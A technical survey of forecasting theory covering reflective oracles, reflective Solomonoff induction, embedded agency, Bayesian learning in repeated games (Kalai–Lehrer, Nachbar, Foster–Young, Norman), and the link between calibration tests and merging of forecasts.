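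Adding the true process to the prior can change the true process. If the forecaster is certain of a fair coin, the true process is a coin of bias 0.1. Suppose we add this coin to the prior and give each hypothesis weight ½. The forecasts now always lie between 0.1 and 0.5, so the true process becomes a coin of bias 0.9, which is not in the prior. An onlooker who keeps their forecasts secret could easily learn this very simple process, but the person whose forecasts drive it cannot. The rule is a noisy version of the diagonal sequence, and unlimited computing power does not help the forecaster against it.

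### What a reflective oracle answers

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposes an oracle that deals with both difficulties, provided that the world can consult the forecasts only through the oracle. Each query asks whether the probability that a given machine outputs a one after a given history is above a given threshold p. The machine may toss coins and call the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes. Each call gets a fresh random answer.

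These answers are enough to find the probability to any accuracy. We first ask about ½, then about ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range of about 0.001.

Suppose a machine outputs a one with probability 0.3, outputs a zero with probability 0.5, and never halts with probability 0.2. The oracle then has to answer as if the probability of a one were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5, which completes the machine's semimeasure to a probability measure.

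To see why the oracle must sometimes randomize, consider a machine that applies the second response rule to itself. It asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting a one is above 0.5. After a yes it outputs a one with probability 0.1, and after a no with probability 0.9. If the oracle always answered yes, the probability would be 0.1, so the answer should have been no. If it always answered no, the probability would be 0.9, so the answer should have been yes. But if it answers yes with probability a, the machine outputs a one with probability

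0.1a + 0.9(1 − a) = 0.9 − 0.8a,

which equals 0.5 when a = 0.5. The threshold is then exactly right, so the oracle is allowed to randomize. This is the only consistent solution, and the correct forecast is 0.5.

Under the original rule, every forecast is still wrong, because the rule depends on the exact value of q and sets the probability to 0.1 when q is 0.5. A machine with a reflective oracle can only compare the forecast with thresholds, and the oracle's answer is random when the forecast equals the threshold. For this machine, a forecast of 0.5 is correct only until the forecaster sees the oracle's answer, after which the correct forecast is 0.1 or 0.9.

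### Why reflective oracles exist

This machine also illustrates the existence proof. The definition requires the oracle to always answer yes if a is below 0.5 and always answer no if a is above 0.5, and allows any random mixture if a is exactly 0.5. The graph of the permitted chance of a yes against a is therefore a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at a = 0.5, and a horizontal line at height 0. This graph has no gaps, so it must cross the diagonal, where the chance of a yes equals a. If the oracle could not randomize, only the two ends of the vertical drop would remain, and the graph would not cross the diagonal.

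Fallenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to all questions at once. They describe a candidate oracle by two infinite tables, one with the chance of a yes to each question and one with each machine's probability of outputting a one. Each pair of tables permits certain new pairs. The answers in a new pair have to fit the mach
probabilities in the old one, and each machine's new probability has to follow from the old pair and the machine's next step of computation. If that step is a call to the oracle, for example, the new probability is an average over the two possible answers. The set of permitted pairs is never empty and contains every mixture of its members, and limits of permitted pairs are also permitted. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that some pair of tables permits itself, and such a pair is a reflective oracle.

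*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a procedure for finding a reflective oracle, which the existence proof does not. At stage k, the procedure assigns approximate answers to the first k questions, as multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs the machines concerned for k steps to check for contradictions. If it finds none, it extends the assignment to the next question, and otherwise it backtracks. It backtracks only finitely often at each stage, so every answer converges and the resulting oracle is limit-computable.

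No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a machine could compute the oracle's answer about the machine itself instead of querying the oracle. The machine could then do the opposite with certainty, and the oracle could no longer avoid the contradiction by randomizing its answer.

### Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle

We now fix one reflective oracle O and take as hypotheses all the measures that machines with access to O produce, after O has completed them. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor define a predictor for this class by sampling. The predictor draws a machine at random, favouring short programs, and accepts it with the probability that the machine gives to the history so far. If it rejects the machine, it draws again, and once it accepts one, it outputs that machine's next bit. This procedure follows Bayes' rule because the probability of accepting a machine is the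 factor by which the rule multiplies that machine's weight.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the construction to weights that an algorithm can only approximate from below, such as Solomonoff's. We write ξ for the resulting predictor. It satisfies

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) for every finite history x

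and every hypothesis ν, where K(ν) is the length of the shortest description of a machine that produces ν. The hypotheses include every computable measure. They also include ξ itself, because a machine with O can compute ξ's forecasts to any accuracy. A world that calls O can therefore contain this predictor and still be one of its hypotheses.

The earlier error bounds also hold here, because their proof uses only dominance. Strong merging also follows directly from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, since ξ is a probability measure and not just a semimeasure.

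This covers worlds that respond to the forecasts. For the first rule, a machine can use O to approximate the current forecast q and then output a one with probability 0.9 − 0.5q. Because this process is one of the hypotheses, the difference between q and 0.9 − 0.5q goes to zero, so q tends to 0.6. The predictor merges strongly with this process, whereas the uniform prior merged only weakly.

We can follow the learning under the second rule in a small version of the predictor. It gives weight w to a machine that queries O on whether the predictor's forecast is above 0.5, then responds as before. It gives the remaining weight to a coin of bias 0.6. The table shows the only consistent values as w rises.

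| Weight on the true hypothesis | Chance that O answers yes | True probability of a one | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.514 | 0.489 | 0.50 |

At first the forecast is above 0.5 whatever the oracle answers, so the answer is always yes and most observations are zeros. These zeros favour the true hypothesis over the coin. Once w reaches 0.2, the oracle's random answers keep the forecast at exactly 0.5, and the true probability approaches 0.5 as w approaches 1. The error exceeds 0.4 at any step where the forecast is not 0.5. If w starts at 0.1, dominance limits the expected sum of squared errors to ½ ln 10 ≈ 1.15, so the expected number of such steps is at most about seven.

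The predictor ξ still has a diagonal sequence. If O is limit-computable, a machine with a halting oracle can produce this sequence, just as it can produce M's. No machine with only O can produce it, because ξ would then learn it. The reflective oracle therefore lets ξ learn worlds that use the same oracle, but not every world with more computing power.

### Learning one regularity in a world that reacts

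A sequence built from M's forecasts can also keep M from learning a simple pattern. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane constructed a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before, using M's forecasts to choose the first bit of each pair. At infinitely many pairs, M assigns the correct copy a probability below some fixed number less than one. A normalized version of M does learn every computable pattern of this kind, provided the pattern determines the bits with certainty.

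Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns such patterns, including those that only set probabilities. For the copying rule, the proof compares ξ with a hypothesis that uses ξ's forecast for the first bit of each pair and gives the copy probability 1. A machine with O can compute this hypothesis, so ξ dominates it. Both have the same log loss on the first bits, so ξ's extra loss comes only from the copies. If the hypothesis has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total log loss on all copies is at most 69.3, and at most 100 copies can receive a probability below ½. These bounds hold on every sequence that follows the rule, whatever produces the first bits. The same argument fails for M, because a hypothesis that uses M's forecasts is not on M's list.

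The result extends to rules that only limit the probability of a one, for instance to between 0.2 and 0.4. If an algorithm can compute the limits and the true process obeys them, the expected sum of the squared distances between the forecasts and the permitted range is at most ½(K + C) ln 2. Here K is the length of the description of the limits and C is a constant. Kosoy's forecaster for incomplete models handles a wider range of partial hypotheses, but Kosoy's theorem gives no such bound.

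The same method shows that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence. Roughly, if the predictor keeps making forecasts in some range, the share of ones that follow approaches the average of those forecasts. Otherwise a hypothesis that shifted those forecasts slightly up or down would gain an unlimited advantage over ξ. On the diagonal sequence, for example, a forecast clearly above 0.5 is always followed by a zero, so the predictor can make such forecasts only finitely often. Its forecasts end up near 0.5, although someone with a halting oracle could predict every bit.

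### The choice of oracle

Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give the same program different behavior. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting a one is above 0.5, then outputs a one if the answer is yes and a zero if it is no. The oracle can consistently answer yes always, no always, or yes with probability ½, so the program describes three different processes, depending on the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues write that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point". The guarantees assume that the predictor and the world use the same one.

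The forecasts can also depend on the oracle when the response rule has several solutions. With the bank-run rule, dominance ensures that the reflective predictor's forecasts approach one of the correct values (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9), but it does not determine which one.

The oracle also affects which processes the predictor can learn. When a machine never halts, an oracle may complete its output in any way, so we could choose an oracle that uses a series of endless loops to record which ordinary programs halt. No machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle, as Leike and colleagues prove, but a machine could solve it with this one. A predictor based on this oracle would learn the diagonal sequence of a predictor based on a limit-computable oracle. The first predictor therefore gives positive probability to that sequence, while the second gives it probability zero. By Nielsen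 and Stewart's result, the first predictor also gives positive probability to polarization. Reflective predictors with different oracles need not dominate each other, whereas Solomonoff's priors from two universal machines always do.

Kusum shows that, for a given oracle, we can choose a predictor whose forecasts contain all the information needed to compute every hypothesis. Kusum lists every hypothesis's forecast for every history. If the nth number in the list is p, the predictor's forecast after n − 1 ones followed by a zero is set to ⅓ + p/3, so 0.6 is recorded as about 0.533. Any sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so changing the forecasts in this way reduces the probability of a history by at most a factor of three. A world that can look up the predictor's forecasts, including those for histories that never occur, needs no separate oracle to compute any of the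 hypotheses.

### How work on embedded agency states the problem

Research on embedded agency studies decision-makers that are part of the world they act in. Much of it starts from AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal decision-maker, which uses a version of Solomonoff's prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* objects that AIXI's hypotheses assume a "Cartesian barrier" through which only observations and actions can pass. But a computer running an approximation of AIXI would be a physical object, and its surroundings could affect it in other ways.

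*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) states the problem in terms of realizability. AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis generates the full history of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, that applies M to this whole history. In a world that returns each action as the next observation, some sequences of actions prevent joint AIXI from learning the rule, by the same construction that prevents M from learning the copying pattern. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would choose those actions. If it uses the normalized prior, it learns every computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions are.

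Joint AIXI also treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose one hypothesis gives pressing a button probability 0.9, and another gives it 0.1. Pressing the button then multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by nine, even if the two agree about everything outside the decision-maker. Ortega's *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (2026) also uses a universal mixture over whole histories, but treats actions as interventions, so in the button example only the world's response could change the odds.

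With a reflective oracle, the decision-maker's own actions can come from one of its hypotheses, so the learning problem becomes realizable. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, mainly because a limit-computable oracle exists. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles and a new variant, the reflective universal inductor, for decision-makers that predict their own behaviour as well as their surroundings.

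These constructions still assume unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation and say it is unclear how such a decision-maker would treat opportunities to improve itself. The guarantees also assume that the predictor always computes the forecasts that its definition specifies, so they do not cover a world that damages or reprograms it. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that reflective oracles do not exist in the real world. Real predictors that reason about each other will be uncertain even about mathematical facts, such as what another predictor's program will output.

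## Learners who predict each other in repeated games

When two people play the same game repeatedly, each tries to predict the other and chooses actions based on those predictions. Each player's forecasts therefore help produce the data that the other is trying to forecast.

A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every history of play. The players' actual strategies together determine the true process μ, a measure over infinite sequences of action pairs. Player 1 knows their own strategy and has a prior over player 2's, which together give a measure ξ₁ over the same sequences. Player 2 likewise has a measure ξ₂. Absolute continuity must hold for both players, so we need μ ≪ ξ₁ and μ ≪ ξ₂. We can't arrange this by adjusting one prior at a time, because changing player 1's prior may change how player 1 plays and so break the condition for player 2.

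### From merging to equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, assume that players know their own payoffs, observe every action and discount the future. Each player chooses a strategy that maximizes expected payoff given their beliefs. Players need not know each other's payoffs or believe that the others are rational. The theorem is:

*If μ is absolutely continuous with respect to every player's measure, then for every ε > 0, with μ-probability one, there is a time after which play is within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium.*

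An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Two sets of strategies are "within ε" of each other if, roughly, they give similar probabilities to future play, apart from events that are unlikely under both.

Wyeth and colleagues describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Kalai and Lehrer used as an example. Suppose that in each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The strategy gₜ cooperates for t rounds and then defects forever, but switches to permanent defection earlier if anyone defects. The strategy g∞ never defects first.

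Suppose each player gives weight ½ to g∞ and 2^(−t−2) to gₜ for t = 0, 1, 2, …, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Defecting while the other still cooperates then yields an average of at most 1.4 per round, while following g∞ yields at least 1.5. Both players therefore follow g∞, so each gave positive weight to the strategy the other follows. After ten rounds of cooperation, the weight each gives to g∞ has risen to 0.999. If each player had instead given weight 0.99 to g₀, both would have defected from the first round. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem does not determine which equilibrium play approaches.

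The proof starts from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which implies that each player's forecasts merge with μ. A strategy that is a best reply to a player's initial beliefs is also a best reply to the updated beliefs after every history the player thought possible. So from some time on, each player plays a best reply to nearly correct forecasts.

This is not yet an equilibrium, because players can be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Suppose both players cooperate forever, each convinced that a defection would bring permanent retaliation, but player 2 would in fact forgive it. Player 1 could gain by defecting but never finds out. To complete the proof, we replace player 2's reaction to a defection with the one player 1 expects, and do the same for player 1's reactions. Actual play stays the same, because nobody defects, and neither player can now gain by defecting. A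 further argument extends this to forecasts that are only nearly correct. The conclusion is therefore only about how the game is played, and the players' actual strategies may be far from an equilibrium.

### A best reply that nobody expected

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem leaves open where suitable beliefs could come from. One suggestion is that all players consider the same countable set of strategies and give each a positive weight. Miller and Sanchirico object that players who agree on such a set in advance have already done most of the learning. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), Nachbar found a more basic problem. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs satisfy a diversity condition, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain they would not play.

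In a draft of the same paper, Nachbar (1996) gives an example from matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the coins match, and loses a dollar if they differ. In the only equilibrium of the repeated game, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability in every round.

Suppose each player believes that the other follows one of three strategies: random choice (weight ½), always heads (¼) or always tails (¼). If player 2 starts with heads, player 1's weight on "always heads" rises to ½, and player 1 expects heads in the second round with probability 0.75. Player 1 should then play heads, or tails if player 2 started with tails. Player 1's best reply therefore depends on the first round, unlike any of the three strategies.

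From the second round on, one best reply for player 1 is to keep playing player 2's first action, and one for player 2 is to keep playing the opposite of player 1's first action. If both start with heads, player 1 plays heads forever and player 2 plays tails in every round after the first. Player 2 wins all of those rounds and correctly becomes certain that player 1 always plays heads. After two rounds, player 1 has seen player 2 play both heads and tails, and so is certain that player 2 chooses at random. Both actions then seem equally good to player 1, who has no reason to change. Player 1's forecast is off by ½ in every round from the third on, and μ is singular with respect to ξ₁.

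### Nachbar's theorem

The general result is in Nachbar (2003), *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2005. For each player, we take the set of strategies that the opponent considers possible, and ask for four properties:

- Learnability: if the players follow any strategies from these sets, each player's forecasts merge almost weakly with the actual play.
- Caution: a set that contains a strategy also contains its simple variants, such as the one that swaps heads and tails. For every strategy that randomizes, it also contains a deterministic one that uses only actions to which the original gives more than some fixed probability.
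- Symmetry: if one player could use a strategy, so could the other, after relabelling the actions.
- Consistency: each player's set contains a strategy that is a best reply to that player's beliefs, or as nearly one as we like, after every history that the player thinks possible.

Nachbar proves that in matching pennies, rock–paper–scissors and many coordination games, no combination of beliefs and sets has all four properties, however patient the players are. The table shows which properties fail for some sets in matching pennies. The last two columns assume beliefs that make the set learnable, if such beliefs exist.

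| Strategies considered possible | Learnable | Cautious and symmetric | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice with equal chances | yes | no | yes |
| Random choice, always heads, always tails | yes | yes | no |
| Every coin of fixed bias | yes | yes | no |
| Every strategy that a computer program can follow | yes | yes | no |
| All strategies | no | yes | yes |

To see why the properties conflict, suppose player 1's set contains a deterministic strategy s. By caution and symmetry, player 2's set contains a strategy that works out what s will do and plays the opposite. Nachbar calls it the "evil twin" of s, and s loses every round against it. By learnability, player 1 would come to expect to lose about a dollar per round, although tossing a coin would reduce the expected loss to zero. So there is some history that player 1 thinks possible after which s is not a best reply.

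Randomizing does not avoid the problem. A randomized strategy is a best reply only if every deterministic strategy it randomizes between is also a best reply, and caution requires the set to include one of them. Nachbar's later paper extends the argument to players who both randomize and only approximately optimize, a case the 1997 paper had left largely unresolved.

The argument applies only to games in which an opponent who knows a player's next action can push that player's payoff below what the player could secure by randomizing. For impatient players, it is enough that neither has a weakly dominant action, one at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. The argument does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma because defection is dominant in each round.

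Limiting the complexity of strategies is a natural way to get cautious and symmetric sets. For example, a set might include only strategies that remember the last ten rounds, or only those that a computer program can follow. If the set is learnable, the best reply is too complex to belong to it. Raising the limit makes the best reply more complex too, so it still falls outside the set. For the set of all computable strategies, the best reply is incomputable, as is Solomonoff's prior.

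Nachbar's theorem shows that cautious beliefs alone cannot guarantee that players will learn, and that some coordination has to be present before play begins. Nachbar does not claim that players must fail to learn.

### Foster and Young's private payoffs

Players can fail to predict each other even if their average behaviour matches equilibrium. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent chooses independently each round with fixed probabilities, estimates those probabilities from past actions and plays a best reply. In matching pennies, each player's share of heads tends to one half, as in equilibrium. The probability each player assigns to the opponent playing heads next also approaches ½, even though the opponent's next action is usually certain, because one action usually looks slightly better to the opponent than the other.

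In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) prove that in some games no learning method avoids this failure. They start with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Before play begins, they add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution on a short interval. Players know this distribution but see only their own payoffs. Players maximize their expected discounted payoffs exactly, and they may learn from past actions by any rule, Bayesian or not.

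If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player's average squared forecast error does not go to zero, so even almost weak merging fails for that player. Play also fails to stay close to equilibrium, even if we ignore a set of rounds whose share goes to zero.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose player 1 gets 1.01 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. If q is player 1's forecast of heads, the expected payoff is 2.01q − 1 from playing heads and 1 − 2q from playing tails. Player 1 is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which requires q to be exactly 2/4.01 ≈ 0.49875. The forecast depends only on the player's initial beliefs and the actions so far, and there are countably many finite histories, so there are only countably many possible forecasts. If the payoff is drawn from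 a continuous distribution, the probability is zero that any of these forecasts equals the value required for randomizing.

Both players therefore choose a definite action in every round. If both also predicted well, the player about to lose would foresee the loss and switch actions. So at least one player's forecast is bad in every round.

Patient players are harder to analyze, because they might follow predictable patterns or accept a loss now for a later gain. Foster and Young show that if both predicted well, there would be a history after which both randomize for many consecutive rounds. Again, this is optimal only for a set of payoffs with probability zero. They extend the result to every finite game by using normally distributed payoff disturbances, which can be large, but then they show only that learning fails with positive probability.

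This result relies on private payoffs and exact optimization, not on Nachbar's ideas of caution and symmetry. A player who tolerates a tiny loss could randomize whenever the two actions have nearly equal expected payoffs, and the argument would no longer apply.

### Learning only what sensible opponents do

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies to Nachbar that players only have to predict the play that results when both follow nearly optimal strategies from a cautious set. They do not have to predict every strategy in the set. Norman proves that if this weaker learnability and consistency both hold, play approaches that of an approximate equilibrium.

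The difference matters in coordination games. In one of Norman's examples, both players get 2 if player 1 chooses heads and player 2 tails, 1 if they choose the reverse, and 0 if they choose the same. The evil twin of "always heads" also always plays heads, so both players get nothing, although the twin could earn 2 per round by switching to tails. Player 1 can therefore ignore this opponent. In matching pennies, by contrast, the evil twin wins every round, so a sensible opponent might well play as the twin does.

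Norman gives a positive result for games in which two players have the same available actions and are in equilibrium exactly when their actions match. Suppose each player has a uniform prior over all strategies that remember at most κ rounds. If κ is large enough, these strategies include nearly optimal replies, and the players learn to predict the resulting play. The prior isn't tailored to one outcome, but both players must know a limit on each other's memory. If they know only that memory is finite, the proof fails, because two strategies that are close at first can start to differ in new ways at any later time.

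Norman's reply gives up the ability to predict every possible opponent, and it does not solve matching pennies. Norman proves that in games of that type, the conflict remains under the weaker condition if players are impatient enough. It also remains at any level of patience if every nearly optimal strategy in the set always gives every action a positive probability.

### Giving up exact optimization

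Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires each player's prior to merge with actual play, which can happen even if a player's best reply lies outside a simple set of strategies. Convergence is therefore still possible when Nachbar's consistency condition fails. Noguchi used this possibility in a 2015 paper on repeated games, separate from the one that characterizes learnable sets. According to Norman, Noguchi constructed priors that lead players to approximate equilibrium in any finite game with perturbed payoffs, subject to a condition on complexity.

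These priors build in a learning procedure based on hypothesis testing. A player who follows it acts on a hypothesis about the opponent, tests it against the opponent's actions, and searches at random for another if it fails. Noguchi chose the priors to take the procedure's consequences into account, so the procedure is rational for players who hold them, even though it would normally look like a departure from Bayesian updating.

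The result assumes that players respond smoothly to their expected payoffs instead of always choosing the action that looks best. If heads is better by 0.005, a player might choose it with probability 0.51, which lowers the expected payoff by about 0.0025. A small change in a forecast then causes only a small change in behaviour. Because the response is continuous, there is always a correct forecast, and no player has to be exactly indifferent between two actions. Norman points out that the result does not contradict Nachbar's conflict in games such as matching pennies, because the payoffs are perturbed.

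### Strategies that can consult a reflective oracle

Players could also keep optimizing exactly if their class of strategies contained their own best replies. Leike and colleagues construct such a class from the strategies that a machine can compute using a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that call the same oracle. The class contains every computable strategy, as well as Bayes-optimal replies to priors over the class.

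The convergence theorem of Leike and colleagues assumes that each player's expected loss compared with the best possible strategy goes to zero. Always choosing Bayes-optimal actions does not guarantee this, because the players do not know the game in advance and a Bayesian may never learn enough to play it well. For example, a player who wrongly believes that an untried action would lead to disaster never tries it, and so never discovers the mistake.

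Thompson sampling meets this requirement. The player draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. For every ε above zero, players who do this converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium by exploring more than their own beliefs would justify. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that they may not end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

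Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper suggested the class would satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but did not prove it. They prove this for Bayesian players in a known repeated game with computable payoffs. They build a strategy ζ that belongs to the class and dominates every strategy in it. Each player's prior treats every opponent as following ζ, so each player's predictions merge strongly with the play of any opponent from the class.

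They then show that the class contains a best reply to this prior. A machine with the oracle can calculate the expected value of each action to any accuracy, but no finite accuracy reveals whether two values are exactly equal. The player therefore asks the oracle about a machine that outputs a one with probability

½ (value of heads − value of tails + 1),

where the values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If heads is worth 0.62 and tails 0.60, this probability is 0.51. The oracle confirms that it is above ½, and the player chooses heads. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly ½, and the oracle may answer at random. Either action is then optimal, so the player simply follows the answer.

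All the players' best replies belong to the class, so ζ dominates them and absolute continuity holds for every player. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that play converges to that of an approximate equilibrium, even if the players don't know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, the players' choices come to look like fair coin tosses, although no player set out to randomize.

The class in this result must lack one of Nachbar's four properties. It is learnable and consistent, and it is closed under relabelling actions and exchanging the players' roles. In matching pennies, it must therefore fail the part of caution that requires deterministic versions of randomizing strategies. Wyeth and colleagues note that the class may not contain deterministic best replies. A player's strategy can depend on the oracle's random answers, and it may be impossible to replace these with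 fixed answers without leaving the class.

Foster and Young's theorem does not conflict with this result either, because it allows exceptions for a set of payoffs with probability zero. The computable payoffs form such a set under a continuous distribution, because there are only countably many of them. For these payoffs, the oracle can produce the exact indifference that has probability zero in Foster and Young's game.

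Wyeth and colleagues also extend the construction to any finite number of actions. They show that, for a given number of players, there are limit-computable Thompson-sampling strategies that work for every computable game. In every such game, for every ε above zero, the probability that each strategy is within ε of a best reply tends to one.

The players must also consult the same oracle. They start without knowing each other's strategies, but the shared oracle already provides some of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain.

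## Checking from the data whether forecasts have become accurate

An observer sees only forecasts and outcomes, not the true probabilities, and so cannot check directly whether the forecasts have merged with those probabilities. The usual check is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. If the forecast was 70% on 1,000 days and the true probability was also 70% each time, about 700 of those days should be rainy, give or take 15. A count of 600 would be strong evidence against the forecasts.

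Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote Philip Tetlock's results for pundits who made ten-year forecasts. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% probability to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time.

Good calibration is less informative than bad calibration. On the alternating sequence 010101…, a constant forecast of 0.5 and a perfect forecast are both calibrated. Forecasts of 0.1 before each 0 and 0.9 before each 1 are not calibrated, though they are much more useful than a constant 0.5.

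An observer can apply a stricter test with a checking rule, which uses the data so far to decide whether to mark the next day. The observer then compares the average forecast on the marked days with the share of ones on those days. On data where a zero follows every one, the constant forecast of 0.5 fails the rule that marks every day after a one. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) makes the same point about a forecaster with a uniform prior over a coin's bias. Suppose the data come from a Markov process in which a one has probability 2/3 after a one and 1/3 after a zero. The forecasts approach 1/2 and are calibrated overall, but on days after a one the share of ones is 2/3.

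### Every Bayesian expects to pass

Dawid proved that Bayesian forecasters are certain they will pass any such check. For every prior ξ and every checking rule, with probability one under ξ, if the rule marks infinitely many days, the gap between the average forecast and the share of ones on those days goes to zero.

The proof uses the error on each marked day, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Under ξ, this error has expected value zero given the past, so errors on different days are uncorrelated. The average of n errors therefore has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), and the average converges to zero by a law of large numbers.

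The theorem holds whatever the true process is, because it concerns only the forecaster's own expectations. If μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, the forecaster will in fact be calibrated with μ-probability one. But a forecaster who is certain that a coin is fair, when its bias is 0.65, will remain certain that the share of ones will approach one half, however long it stays near 65%.

Dawid found this disturbing. A forecaster who notices that only 20% of their "30%" days were rainy might sensibly start saying 20%. But the prior already specifies what to forecast after such a record, so this correction departs from Bayes' rule. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own priors as tentatively as they would a statistical system, and replace them if they perform badly. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane replied that no finite record contradicts a claim about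 a limit. He added that someone who has really stated a full prior has already decided how to respond to every record.

The theorem also requires forecasters to learn the outcomes as they go. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that, without this feedback, a person who regards a set of events as exchangeable (the order makes no difference) expects to be calibrated on them only if they also regard the events as independent.

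### Which tests match which kind of merging

Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1999) proved in *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging* that notions of merging are equivalent to notions of calibration. They correspond as follows, where the forecaster must pass every rule of the given type with μ-probability one.

| Kind of merging | What the rules test | Which days they may mark |
|---|---|---|
| Almost weak | the next observation | any days that keep making up at least some positive share of the total |
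| Weak | the next observation | any days |
| Strong | any event that finitely many further observations settle, however many | any days, but each new test starts after the last one is settled |

For weak merging, suppose that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. By Dawid's theorem applied to μ, the average true probability on any marked days matches the share of ones, so the average forecast does too. Conversely, suppose that with positive probability the forecast is too high by more than ε infinitely often. A rule that marks exactly those days shows that the forecasts are miscalibrated, because the share of ones matches the average true probability and the average forecast is higher than that by more than ε. The same argument works for forecasts that are too low. For strong merging, the rule picks disputed events as Miller and Sanchirico's bettors do.

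Earlier examples show the differences between the rows. When a coin is biased only on tosses numbered by a power of two, the fair-coin forecaster passes every rule in the first row but fails the rule that marks those tosses. When the true process produces only ones, Laplace's rule passes every test of the next observation, but it fails if we test after n ones whether the next n² observations will all be ones. This always happens, yet Laplace's rule gives it a probability of 10/91 ≈ 0.11 when n is 9, and the probability tends to zero as n grows.

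### Passing without knowing anything

In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can be calibrated on every sequence by choosing forecasts partly at random. Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* gives a simple version in which the forecaster announces only 1/4 or 3/4. To pass, the forecaster needs the outcome to be 1, in the long run, on at most half of the days with forecast 1/4 and at least half of the days with forecast 3/4.

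Let a be the number of ones on days when the forecaster announces 1/4, minus half the number of those days. Let b be half the number of days when the forecaster announces 3/4, minus the number of ones on those days. The forecaster does badly only if a or b becomes large. If b is zero or negative, the forecaster announces 3/4. If b is positive but a is not, the forecaster announces 1/4. If both are positive, the forecaster announces 1/4 with probability b/(a + b) and 3/4 otherwise.

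For example, if a = 3 and b = 1, the forecaster announces 1/4 with probability 1/4. If a one follows, a rises by 1/2 with probability 1/4 and b falls by 1/2 with probability 3/4. The expected value of a² + b² rises by 1/4, and it rises by the same amount if a zero follows. When a or b is negative, we count it as zero, and the increase is still at most 1/4 per day. After 10,000 days the expected sum of squares is therefore at most 2,500, so a and b are typically no larger than about 50, which is half a percent of the number of days. An adversary who chooses the sequence can know this method and all past forecasts, but not the result of the next random draw.

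Randomizing matters because an adversary can always defeat a forecaster whose next announcement is predictable. Oakes (1985) constructs a process in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and never equals it, as in the response rules discussed earlier. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, and Finite Recall*, Foster and Hart (2015) show that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration without randomizing under a weaker standard, in which the observer pools nearby forecasts.

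The ignorant forecaster can pass stricter checks too. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proves that for any countable list of checking rules based on past data, some forecaster passes them all on every sequence. The list can include every computable rule, but the forecaster's method is then incomputable. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, extend the result to rules that also depend on the current forecast.

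### Why this does not contradict the equivalence

Merging requires a forecaster to pass uncountably many checking rules. The rule that exposes a bad forecaster selects the days on which the forecast is too high, and we need to know μ to write that rule down. A forecaster who doesn't know μ can be designed to pass every rule on any given countable list, but Lehrer shows that no countable list can replace the full set. Foster and Vohra describe calibration as a guarantee that forecasts will agree with the data in hindsight, and merging as a guarantee about future data.

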